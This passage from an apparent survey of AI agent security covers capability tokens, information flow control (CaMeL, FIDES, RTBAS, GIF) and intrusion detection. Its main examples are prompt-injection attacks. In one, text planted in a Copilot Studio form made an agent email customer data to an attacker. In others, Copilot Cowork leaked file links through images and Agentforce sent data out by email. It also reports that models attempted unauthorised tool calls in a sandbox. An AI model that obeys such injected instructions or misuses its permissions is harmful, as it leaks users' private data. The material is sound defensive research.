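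To remove the deadline, the bookkeeping agent would need s₂, which it cannot recover from s₃. Adding "up to £5,000" would not help, because the £480 limit still applies. But the chain protects the bank only from recipients of the narrowed token. If the assistant keeps the original token, a hidden instruction can make the assistant use it.

Revocation also takes planning. The bank can cancel the identifier n, which disables the original token and every token derived from it. The bookkeeping agent's copy can be cancelled on its own only if the assistant added a condition requiring fresh confirmation from another service, which can later refuse. Like Redell's forwarder, which works in much the same way, this condition must be in place before anything goes wrong.

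Macaroons are strings of text, so an agent can leak them. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes how download links could leak in a similar way. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent, could email the user's own inbox without approval, and its messages could contain images from outside websites. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that require no login. A prompt injection could therefore leak such a link to an attacker through an image request when the user opened the message. The link named a file and permitted its download, as a capability should, but it worked for anyone who had a copy. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping tokens out of the model's text. The model can instead refer to a token by a label such as "payment 1", and ordinary code attaches the real token.

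### What agent frameworks check by default

Most agents use neither narrow tokens nor an equivalent check. In June 2026, David Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, published the audit *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. He examined the public code of the Stripe toolkit and of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents. He looked for any fixed rule that checks the values in a model's tool call before the tool runs, and refuses the call if the check fails.

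None of the three had such a rule by default. They did control which tools the agent could use, which Zuvic calls "capability gating", a term unrelated to capability tokens. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the values the model supplies. They can check an account number's format, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. Developers can add human approval or other checks. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the kinds of operation and issue restricted keys, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Zuvic did not audit Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

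To demonstrate the gap, Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system, and the account changed. A similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result. He then sent the LangChain call through ScopeGate, his own checking program, which refused it because the new account was not on the merchant's approved list.

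He also measured how often models attempt unauthorised calls when the planted text presents those calls as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3 per cent for 12 cheaper models and 18.9 per cent for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within both groups and ranged overall from 100 per cent for GPT-4o mini, an older model, to zero for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also depended heavily on the attack's wording. GLM-4.7 attempted 28.3 per cent of the calls when the instruction was crude and all of them when it seemed to belong to the task. These were attempts in a sandbox, so the rates do not show how often real systems are breached.

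ScopeGate checks that the tool is on an approved list, that restricted values such as account numbers are approved, that the amount is within a ceiling and, where necessary, that the call carries an identifier to prevent repeats. If any check fails or causes an error, it refuses the call. It stopped all 48 of Zuvic's prepared attacks. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that had 40 attempts and could read the reason for each refusal. The prepared attacks had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. The special value "not a number" passed because it never counts as greater than any number. The current version requires a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

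Zuvic built both the defence and the tests, and measured wrongful refusals on only ten legitimate calls. The finding about the frameworks is stronger than the one about ScopeGate because anyone can read the frameworks' public code.

ScopeGate is a reference monitor with lists of approved values, not a capability system, so it reopens the old dispute about whether lists can solve Hardy's problem. Tyler Close, a capability researcher, argued in *ACLs Don't* that they cannot once three parties who distrust each other are involved. According to *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a summary of his paper by Google's Gemini model on a capability mailing list, Close's reason is that a list system identifies the immediate sender of a request but not who prompted the sender to make it.

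A demonstration by the French security company Quarkslab supports a more moderate view. Its engineers built a medical assistant with a tool that fetched a patient's history by number, and the assistant gave one patient another's records on request. When they instructed the model to serve only the logged-in patient, the direct request failed, but the same request hidden in a web page still worked. The engineers then made the tool compare the requested number with the logged-in patient's, which stopped the attack. This ordinary access check was enough because every request should have used the logged-in patient's authority. They also offered a shorter version in which the model supplies no number and the tool always fetches the logged-in patient's file. This is close to Hardy's remedy, since the model can no longer name the wrong file.

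### One patched path in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building company agents, shows the difference between blocking one attack and reducing an agent's authority. Capsule Security found a flaw in it in November 2025. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026 and listed it as CVE-2026-21520 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Capsule published the details in April.

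The attack began with a form that anyone could fill in. The VentureBeat report *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) explains that the attacker wrote text in the comment field that imitated a system message. Copilot Studio joined this text directly to the agent's own instructions. In Capsule's test, the agent then looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to the attacker. Microsoft's safety software flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway. A separate filter for data leaks did not react, because the agent had sent the email through an approved Outlook function. (The headline refers to this test and not to a failure of the later patch.)

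Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record, rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and classes it as command injection. Programmers usually prevent command injection by neutralising the special characters that would turn data into commands. English has no such characters, and any sentence can be an instruction. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) gives the root cause as the lack of a reliable separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In the SC Media commentary *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale writes that the patch closed one route for data to leave but did not address the confused deputy problem.

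Salesforce's experience with its Agentforce product supports him. In September 2025, after researchers found a way to leak customer data through web addresses, the company restricted which addresses its agents could use. Capsule then got data out by email, which the agents still had permission to send. Copilot Studio had an earlier flaw, which Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* dates to February 2025. Microsoft fixed it within two months, but the researchers who found it wrote on the Cloud Security Alliance's website that the fix seemed mainly to filter out malicious prompts like theirs.

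The pattern has continued in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate assistant for office work. On 3 December, a year after a similar flaw called EchoLeak, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more ways to steal data from Copilot. Each began with an email the victim did not have to open. Microsoft has patched all three, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers know of no affected customers.

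Removing the Copilot Studio agent's ambient authority would mean giving each run a token for the form it is processing and perhaps another for replying to a fixed address. A false system message could still mislead the model, but that run could not open the customer lists. The agent also could not look up a customer's history unless something other than the form's text determined whose history it needed.

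### From computer markets to *Gaming the Future*

Capability researchers were thinking about artificial intelligence long before anyone built agents like these. The idea of capabilities probably goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, according to the programmers' blog Habitat Chronicles (2017). In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler published a set of papers on "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. Miller was later lead author on *Capability Myths Demolished*, and Drexler is better known for his work on nanotechnology.

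Miller and Drexler imagined networks in which programs with different owners would buy and sell services, storage and processor time. Capabilities would act as property rights, because a program could use or sell only what it held a token for. Prices would direct resources to the programs whose work others found useful. Miller and Drexler hoped such a market, like a human economy, could draw on more knowledge than any single program contained and so become more intelligent than its parts.

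Miller later considered why one program should expect another to carry out its requests. In *The Elements of Decision Alignment* (2016), he and Bill Tulloh compared this problem to the difficulties an employer has with an employee. Limiting what the other party may do is one of several remedies, along with choosing whom to ask, explaining the request and monitoring the result.

*Gaming the Future* (2022), by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Miller, applies these ideas to advanced AI. It came out of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Peterson helped found. The institute now gives a prize for usable security in Hardy's name, according to the software company TinyFish. The book treats civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists, made up of people and institutions that cooperate voluntarily despite having different aims. It proposes adding AI systems as new participants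 and keeping power spread among many of them. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller distrust plans that rely on one dominant AI having the right values. Since a powerful attacker could take over today's insecure computers, they also want to rebuild important software on capability systems such as seL4, an operating system kernel whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

The proposal works only if no participant becomes strong enough to overpower the others or persuasive enough to talk them out of their tokens. Tokens can stop a program from taking what it has no right to, but a person can still be persuaded to hand it over.

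### Where the comparison with the compiler breaks down

Hardy's compiler could identify who was running it, but when the customer typed a file name in the place meant for one, it used the wrong authority to open the file. An agent can also be wrong about who is instructing it, because its model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Even an agent that keeps its tokens perfectly separate and chooses the right one for each action may therefore be carrying out the instructions of a stranger who has never been a user of the system.

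Suppose the user asks the assistant to send her tax records to her accountant and to answer the day's messages. It now needs one token to read the records and another to reply to the people who wrote to her, including the stranger. Each token is reasonable on its own, but together they allow the theft. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls this "capability chaining".

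Capability designers can reply that the user should grant the combination of permissions she wants, not each permission separately. Semgrep describes a token that combines a camera, a clock, a location sensor and a signing key, so that its holder can produce authenticated photographs but cannot use the camera separately. A token to "send these records to this accountant" would work the same way, and the assistant would never need to read the records. This helps only where someone foresees the combination. A more general answer is to track the data after the agent has read it. Google DeepMind's CaMeL does this with tags, which its designers also call capabilities.

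An agent can also misuse a narrow permission without exceeding it. If it is allowed to reply to one customer, it can send that customer a false promise, and no check on the recipient will catch it. Zuvic acknowledges that ScopeGate does not make a model's text safe, but he points out that the check works the same way whether the model is following a hidden instruction or a backdoor planted during training. The same reasoning covers a misaligned model with its own aims, since a bank can refuse a payment to a stranger without the user knowing why the model attempted it.

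The hardest practical problem is writing the grant. "Pay the invoice I approved" doesn't specify a payee, amount or expiry date, so someone or something has to supply them, and the user may not be available. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, has to authorise payments without the user's continuous presence.

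Zuvic would take the details from records that people control, such as a list of approved accounts. He rules out any policy that comes even indirectly from a model's output, because an attacker who misleads the model could then also change the policy. That would exclude Conseca and Progent, in which models write the rules. His approach suits a merchant with a few known accounts better than a user whose requests change often.

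Kale proposes a "signed intent digest". Software outside the model computes a code from the user's original request and the operation it requires, then signs the code. Each tool refuses any operation that does not match. This would stop an agent from resetting a password when the user had asked for a summary. But some program still has to work out which operation the request requires, and if the operation is specified only as "send email", a reply to a colleague and a leak to a stranger both match. For serious actions, Kale would also have the agent prepare a draft, which a separate tool checks before carrying it out, with human approval if necessary. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, objected to a similar suggestion from Salesforce, telling VentureBeat that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "not really an agent".

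Capability designers had their own answer before agents existed. In CapDesk, an experimental desktop from the early 2000s, a program started with no access to the user's files. When the user picked a file in the usual "open" window, the system gave the program a token for that file, so choosing the file also granted access to it. An accounting program could do the same for the assistant by creating the payment token when the user clicks on invoice 1042, with the payee and amount taken from the approved record. The user would not have to answer an extra prompt or write a policy. The method is less useful for a request like "deal with anything urgent", because the user cannot click on the right message until somebody has read them all.

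## Where may the data an agent reads end up?

A user who asks her assistant to "deal with anything urgent" has to let it read all her messages, including any hostile ones. Information flow control allows this and restricts where the data can go afterwards. The tradition grew out of Lampson's 1973 confinement problem, the problem of how to stop a program from leaking the private data it needs for its job. Once the assistant has opened her tax records, it is in much the same position as Lampson's untrusted program, except that one email from a stranger may be enough to make it leak them, even if its developers were honest.

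### Denning's lattice

Denning's 1976 solution labels every piece of data and fixes in advance which labels data may move between. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data with label ℓ₁ may flow to a place with label ℓ₂. With two secrecy labels, public ⊑ secret, so public text may go into a secret file but not the reverse. The join of two labels, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, is the least restrictive label that both may flow to, so the join of public and secret is secret. A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a join and a greatest lower bound, which is the most restrictive label that may flow to both.

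One rule then covers every computation. If a program produces y from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

label(y) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ).

A summary of a secret document and a public document is treated as secret, even if every sentence in it comes from the public document. This means nobody has to know what the program did with its inputs.

Labels can also list who may read a document. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), describes how to combine such labels. A text based on two documents gets the join of their labels, which keeps only the people on both lists. If the user and her accountant may read the tax records, and the user and a supplier may read a certain email, then only the user may read a text based on both.

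In 1977 Kenneth Biba applied the same idea to trust. Here trusted ⊑ untrusted, so trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not influence anything that has to be trusted, such as the choice of whom to pay. The join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted, so a result that depends on even one untrusted source is itself untrusted.

The strongest guarantee in this tradition is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It means that changing a system's secret inputs never changes anything a public observer can see. Few practical systems achieve it, and the agent designs below provide weaker guarantees.

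### The tax records, with labels

Suppose that the assistant has read the stranger's email, followed the hidden instruction and opened the tax records. Its context, meaning all the text the model works from, now contains three items:

| Text | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | public | trusted |
| The stranger's email | secret | untrusted |
| The tax records | secret | trusted |
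| **Whatever the model writes next** | **secret** | **untrusted** |

The last row joins the labels from the other rows. The policy for email to outside addresses requires public content and a decision based on trusted text, so the request to forward the records meets neither requirement. Ordinary code compares the labels and blocks the call.

Even if the email's instructions fully control the model, the model can't edit the label, which depends on what went into the context. The label would stay the same if the model translated the records into French or hid the figures in a poem. An attacker therefore can't get past this check by trying different wordings, as they might with a filter that looks for suspicious phrases.

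This protection assumes that the labels are right and that the check covers every way out, including the reference field on a payment.

Under the same rule, everything the assistant decides after reading the stranger's email is untrusted, even the payment that the user approved. The two best-known designs avoid this by keeping the email away from the model that makes the decisions. Both build on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a second, isolated model reads untrusted text.

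### CaMeL makes the plan before anyone reads the mail

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") has a privileged model, which plans, and a quarantined model, which only reads. The technology news site TechSpot describes how they work together. For the email assistant, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch today's messages, have them summarised, fetch the approved invoice, pay it, show the summary.
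2. A secure interpreter runs the program and stores the messages in a variable. The privileged model knows the variable's name but never sees its contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns a summary. It has no tools and no memory, so the hidden instruction can spoil the summary but can't add a line to the program.
4. The interpreter records where every value came from. The summary carries a tag showing that it derives from email.
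5. Before each sensitive action, the interpreter checks those tags. If untrusted content has affected a value that matters, it can block the action or ask the user.

The last two steps are needed because a fixed program can still use bad data. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in her supplier's latest message. The program is what she wanted, but an attacker who can fake that message can supply his own address. The tag on the address lets the interpreter catch this.

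Security commentators welcomed the design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years and that CaMeL broke the trend. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) said it seemed like "an important advance".

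The CaMeL paper came out in March 2025, and the published version appeared at the SaTML conference in March 2026. Two other teams have since run the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the designers' released code and reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks (30 per cent) without attacks, and 31 per cent under attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 of the 97. *Kairos* (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies enforced and three different underlying models. Average attack success ranged from 0 to 0.4 per cent, and task success under attack ranged from 26 to 41 per cent.

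Both papers come from researchers promoting a competing design, who had little reason to tune CaMeL for the models they chose, so the low task success may be partly due to poor tuning. The near-zero attack success is more convincing, because competitors had good reason to look for attacks that worked.

CaMeL's design accounts for some of the lost tasks. Its planner, like Conseca's policy writer, has trouble when the steps of a task depend on an email it isn't allowed to read.

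### FIDES hides text as it arrives

FIDES, the system in Costa and colleagues' paper, keeps the usual agent loop. The planning model chooses one action, sees the result and chooses the next, but FIDES hides the parts of a result that would taint the planner:

1. The user's request arrives, and the context starts out as trusted and public.
2. The assistant fetches the day's email. Each field comes back with its own label, so the date may be trusted while the message body is untrusted.
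3. FIDES compares each label with the label of the context. A field that would make the context more restricted goes into a variable, and the planner sees only a name such as "#read_emails_0.body". The other fields stay visible.
4. The planner can hand a variable to another tool unopened, or have an isolated model summarise it. The summary goes into a new variable, with the join of the labels of everything that went into it.
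5. If the planner has to know what a message says, it can open the variable, and the context takes on the message's label. It can also ask the isolated model a question that allows only certain answers, such as yes or no.
6. A policy engine checks every tool call before it runs.

The engine applies two main rules, separately or together depending on the tool. The first requires both the decision to take a consequential action, such as a payment, and the details of that action to be trusted. The second lets a tool send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can vary the rules for each part of a call. For example, they can require that the decision to send a message and the recipient come from trusted text, but let the message include material from the web.

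Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. The figures here come from the second version of their paper and are averages over five runs. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers rejected after inspecting them.) The policy checks alone were enough to stop the attacks, and the hiding of text recovered some of the usefulness that they cost. With GPT-4o as the model and no attacks under way, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

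| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the four settings weighted equally, enforcement cut the ordinary agent's task success from 84 to 42 per cent, and FIDES raised it to 50. Many of the remaining failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or called tools it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Both models are old now, and current ones would probably lose less task success.

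Other tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. In about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks, what the agent should do depends on what it reads, for example when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. A policy that treats the file as untrusted has to block this. One banking task of this kind succeeded by luck. The user had asked the agent to change the password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The model read the amounts, which were trusted, treated a large one as suspicious and changed the password without reading the untrusted descriptions.

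Two features of the test make the perfect security score less impressive. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. The policies also allow some harm, since an attacker could still send an email that instructs the isolated model to return an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver it.

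FIDES also gives a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It stops the contents of secret data from flowing out, a property called explicit secrecy, but an observer can still learn something about the data from the agent's actions. If the assistant looks at the tax records to decide whether to pay an invoice today or next month, the supplier learns a little about the user's finances from the payment date. Costa and colleagues think full noninterference would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use a tool with public effects again.

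*SPA* (2026) is stricter about decisions. It checks the plan line by line and labels the conditions under which each line runs. If secret data determines whether a step happens, that step counts as secret too. Similarly, every action inside a loop over a list of untrusted messages counts as untrusted.

### Why everything ends up with every label

A tool can read a conventional program's source code and work out which variables affect a result. A language model computes each word from all the text before it, so any input can affect any output, and the only safe assumption is that every input does. As an agent works, its context picks up more and more labels, and soon the agent can't do anything important. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion. This happened to the ordinary agent with policy checks in the table above, whose Slack score fell from 93.3 to 20 per cent.

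Dividing the work among several agents can slow the spread, because a hostile email then taints only the agent that reads it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested this in a simulation without language models. Each task consisted of up to 20 tool calls, some of which brought in secret data, and an agent that received secret data was treated as secret from then on. They measured loss as the share of calls that introduced secret data or ran after the agent had received some.

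Labels spread least when agents could talk to each other directly, because their messages then didn't taint any agents in between. With four secret calls in a 20-call task, a team that routed everything through a central coordinator lost about five percentage points more than the best possible arrangement. Larger teams lost less, and so did teams that gave all the sensitive tools to the same few agents. But someone has to monitor every connection, and a fully connected team of 5 agents has 10 connections, while a team of 20 has 190. Even the best arrangement didn't stop the labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to remove them.

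### Which inputs really mattered?

The other approach is to find out which inputs influenced an output and pass on only their labels. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, was an early attempt. Their method looks for a smaller set of documents that leads to a similar answer, so the answer doesn't need the labels of the others. In tests with an agent, the method gave better labels in more than 85 per cent of cases than asking the model to predict them. It can be slow, because it has to try many combinations of documents.

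*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the judgement in one step. Before the agent acts, a screener picks out the passages that matter for the next action. The screener is either a second language model or a small network that uses a model's attention scores for each passage. The system joins the labels of those passages into one and blanks out everything in the context with a more restrictive label than that. A wrong choice by the screener therefore can't cause a leak. If the screener overlooks the tax records, the model doesn't see them, and the task may fail. When an action would break the policy, RTBAS prompts the user to decide.

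On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. The testers skipped any call that would have needed the user's approval. Compared with an undefended agent, task success under attack fell by less than 1 per cent with the language-model screener and by 3 per cent with the other. Without attacks, it fell by 10 and 7.4 per cent respectively. Success was worse than average on Slack tasks, where it fell to between 22 and 33 per cent because so many of them involve acting on website content. The screeners also roughly doubled the running time.

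One attack got through because RTBAS didn't track the text that contained it. The testers had marked that text as trusted because the user appeared to have written it. Zhong and colleagues point out that any form of flow control has this weakness.

Two projects from 2026 try to measure influence more precisely. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after the agent has finished. It builds a graph of where each piece of text came from, including text that the agent saved in one session and used in another. For each sensitive action, it looks for traces of untrusted text, including paraphrases. If it finds none, it replaces the untrusted text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. This second test is for cases where an email changes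 what an agent does without any of its words appearing in the result.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios. Untrusted data affected the action in 200 of them. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, which they used as a detector for comparison, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, which combines both kinds of error and has a maximum of 1.

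The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, which is meant to prevent bad flows, not explain them afterwards. It raised no alarms on 4 of the 20 agent frameworks tested, which accounts for 40 of its misses and may reflect how the testers connected it. The systems did about equally well on two older benchmarks built by other researchers. NeuroTaint doesn't block flows, so its results could help an investigator find the email that caused a leak, but only after the tax records had leaked.

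The most mathematical attempt comes from Columbia University. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, treat influence as a quantity that can be measured in bits. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. GIF considers small random changes, with variance τ, to the numbers for one passage T, and measures how far they shift the model's probabilities for the next word. A matrix M records how sensitive those probabilities are to a change in each direction. The score for the passage is

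½ log det(I + τM),

where I is the identity matrix. If no change to the passage affects the next word, M is zero and so is the score. In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in his CV telling a hiring agent to recommend him at a salary of $200,000. The hidden instruction contributes 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, the employer's own criteria 27 and the rest of the text 16.

Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the score doesn't underestimate the true flow of information, apart from an error that becomes negligible as τ approaches zero. The proof covers only tiny changes around one particular prompt, so it doesn't apply when an attacker replaces whole sentences.

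The scores are still useful in practice. The researchers checked whether the highest-scoring words belonged to planted instructions or private data more often in runs where the agent broke the rules than in runs where it followed them. GIF ranked a random rule-breaking run above a random compliant one 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on how many words it considered. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 73 to 87 per cent and cost about nine times as much. The test relied on the benchmarks' record of which words were planted or private, which a real defender wouldn't have. Štorek and colleagues therefore gave the top passages to a language model and had it allow or refuse the action. With three passages highlighted, the small model Qwen 3 8B did as well as GPT-5.5 on two prompt injection benchmarks, at less than an eightieth of the cost.

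This leaves the final decision to a language model, which an attacker can try to fool. CaMeL and FIDES complete fewer tasks, but they don't leave that decision to a model.

### Who may make an exception?

Strict flow rules forbid some things a user may want an agent to do, such as sending her tax records to a new accountant or following the instructions in a supplier's manual. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the two standard exceptions. Declassification permits a specified release of secret data, such as sending these records to this accountant. Endorsement lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, such as using the manual's steps to reset a printer.

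The labels can't show when an exception is justified. Sending the records to an accountant and sending them to a thief both move data from a secret file to an outside address. The difference is what the user wants, which the assistant can't reliably work out from a context that contains the thief's email. If the assistant could grant exceptions, the thief could get the records by persuading it to grant one.

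Several designs from 2026 therefore keep the decision away from the model:

- *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a language model point to evidence about whether a release is safe, but its explanation can't authorise the release by itself.
- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, gives endorsement no effect when untrusted text led the program to the endorsing step. In this model, endorsement also can't make a secret public.
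- *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to one sender, one recipient and the exact content, and allows it once. An approval to send last year's return to the accountant wouldn't cover this year's, or a second copy. The system can't control what the accountant does with it.

FIDES's restricted questions are a milder kind of exception. A developer may decide that a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted email is safe to act on, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. This is reasonable for "Does anyone want a meeting?" but less so for "Has the supplier changed its bank account?", where the attacker needs only a yes. Small answers also add up, since twenty of them can distinguish over a million possibilities. But the join of two yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label, so the labels don't show how many questions the agent has asked.

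In all these systems, somebody has to write the release rules beforehand or approve each case as it comes up. Approving each case brings back the problem of tired users described in the earlier section, most of whom let a dangerous command through. Flow control can at least make the prompts rarer and more informative. In a test of privacy leaks with 37 cases, Zhong and colleagues found that asking before every call was unnecessary about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for RTBAS with its language-model screener. RTBAS failed to ask when it should have in 4 of the 37 cases, compared with 19 for a system that never asked.

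### Two rules that need no labels

Most people who set up an agent will never define a lattice, but *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a test they can apply without one. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, no way to send it out, or no untrusted text through which the attacker can give it instructions.

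Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) covered that November in his blog series *Prompt injection*, turns this into a limit for each session. An agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the developers should add another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting files or making payments.

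Both are crude flow rules. They make sure that no complete route exists from where data enters to where it might leave, whereas flow control follows the data along that route. So nobody has to label anything or guess what influenced the model.

The email assistant fails both tests, but the user could split its work between two sessions. One would read and summarize the day's messages but could not send anything. The other would pay the invoice from the approved record without opening the mail. The hidden instruction could then only spoil the summary. The user must not paste that summary into the second session, however, because it is untrusted text and neither rule labels it as such.

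Because the Rule of Two is so simple, it restricts some useful work. An assistant that answers customers' questions needs to read strangers' messages, look up accounts and send replies, so the rule always requires supervision. A system that labels data could send a reply that used nothing secret and block only the others.

The rules also allow some harmful combinations. An agent that updates a shop's public website has no private data, but if it reads customers' comments, a customer could post one instructing it to cut every price to a penny. The trifecta doesn't cover this because nobody steals data, and the Rule of Two permits it because the agent has only two of the three properties.

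Owners can also overlook ways an agent can send data out. Images in emails that Copilot Cowork sent to its own user were enough to leak a file, though such emails hardly seem like external communication.

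## Can an agent's bad behaviour be caught as it happens?

A flow rule covers only the exits its author thought of. Intrusion detection is meant to catch misuse that gets past such rules. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, 2022) traces the tradition's tools to an early realisation that fully and provably protecting a computer system is practically infeasible.

### Anderson's three insiders

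The founding document is James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980). James Anderson, who had written the Air Force study, wrote it for a customer that kept years of accounting data, taken from records of computer use, on tape. Such audit trails rarely gave security officers what they needed. Anderson proposed a program that would search the records for signs of misuse.

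He separated outsiders, who first have to get into the computer, from three kinds of insider. In order of increasing difficulty for the person reading the records, they are:

- **The masquerader**, who uses someone else's identity and password. The computer can't tell him from the real user, but his work comes on top of hers. It may therefore show up as logins at odd hours or an unusual volume of data.
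- **The legitimate user**, who misuses access that he really has. His records may look normal because he has good reason to be logged in.
- **The clandestine user**, who has gained control of the machine itself and can avoid or suppress the recording. Anderson called him "the little man who isn't there".

A thief with a stolen agent token would be a masquerader. An agent with administrator rights over the computer that stores its logs could act as a clandestine user. The email assistant that forwards the tax records is a legitimate user, because it has permission to read the records and send mail.

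Anderson thought that once computers had proper access controls, audit trails would be "virtually the only method" of detecting actions that were authorised but excessive. He also thought the excess had to be large to be detected, and doubted that any statistical method could catch an employee who printed Snoopy calendars or extracted two more records than his job required. An agent that attaches one set of tax records to one email exceeds its task by a similarly small amount.

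### Profiles and signatures

Anderson pointed out that searching for "abnormal" use requires some idea of what is normal for each user. Denning's 1987 paper, *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, turned this into a general design. Each audit record in her model lists the actor, the action, its target, any error, the resources used and the time. The system uses these records to build profiles of normal behaviour, such as how many files a user reads in a day.

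One of her tests uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of past observations. A new observation x is abnormal if it falls outside the range

μ − dσ ≤ x ≤ μ + dσ,

where the operator chooses d. Whatever shape the distribution has, at most 1/d² of it lies outside this range, so with d = 4 the test flags no more than one normal observation in sixteen. Denning also described fixed thresholds and models of which events usually follow which.

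Suppose the assistant sends an average of 12 emails each morning, with a standard deviation of 3. If the alarm is set at four standard deviations above the average (d = 4), it sounds above 24 emails. Forwarding the tax records to a stranger raises the count from 12 to 13, so the alarm doesn't sound. A profile of the addresses to which the assistant sends attachments would catch the same email at once, because the stranger's address is new. The choice of measurement therefore matters more here than the statistics, and somebody has to make it before knowing what the attack will look like.

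Profiles also need a stable history. A new agent has none, and an old one may behave differently the day after its developer replaces the underlying model. Anderson noticed a related problem with people who normally work at any hour of any day, since no login time is abnormal for them. The same is true of the many agents that work around the clock. But a company that runs thousands of copies of one agent can pool their records and learn what is normal much faster than it could for one employee.

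In signature detection, defenders record the patterns that known attacks leave behind, such as a particular command or piece of hostile code, and software searches for them. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a broader category, policy detection, in which the designers decide in advance what behaviour is undesirable. A signature alarm is usually easy to understand because it names the attack it matched, but the method misses attacks that nobody has recorded. Axelsson warns that making a signature more general to cover more variations also produces more false alarms. A profile of a user's normal behaviour can catch a new attack, but it also flags a user who has just changed accountants.

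### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector flags 99 per cent of malicious calls and only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day, this happens:

| | Malicious calls | Harmless calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.9 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| No alarm | 0.1 | 998,990 | about 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

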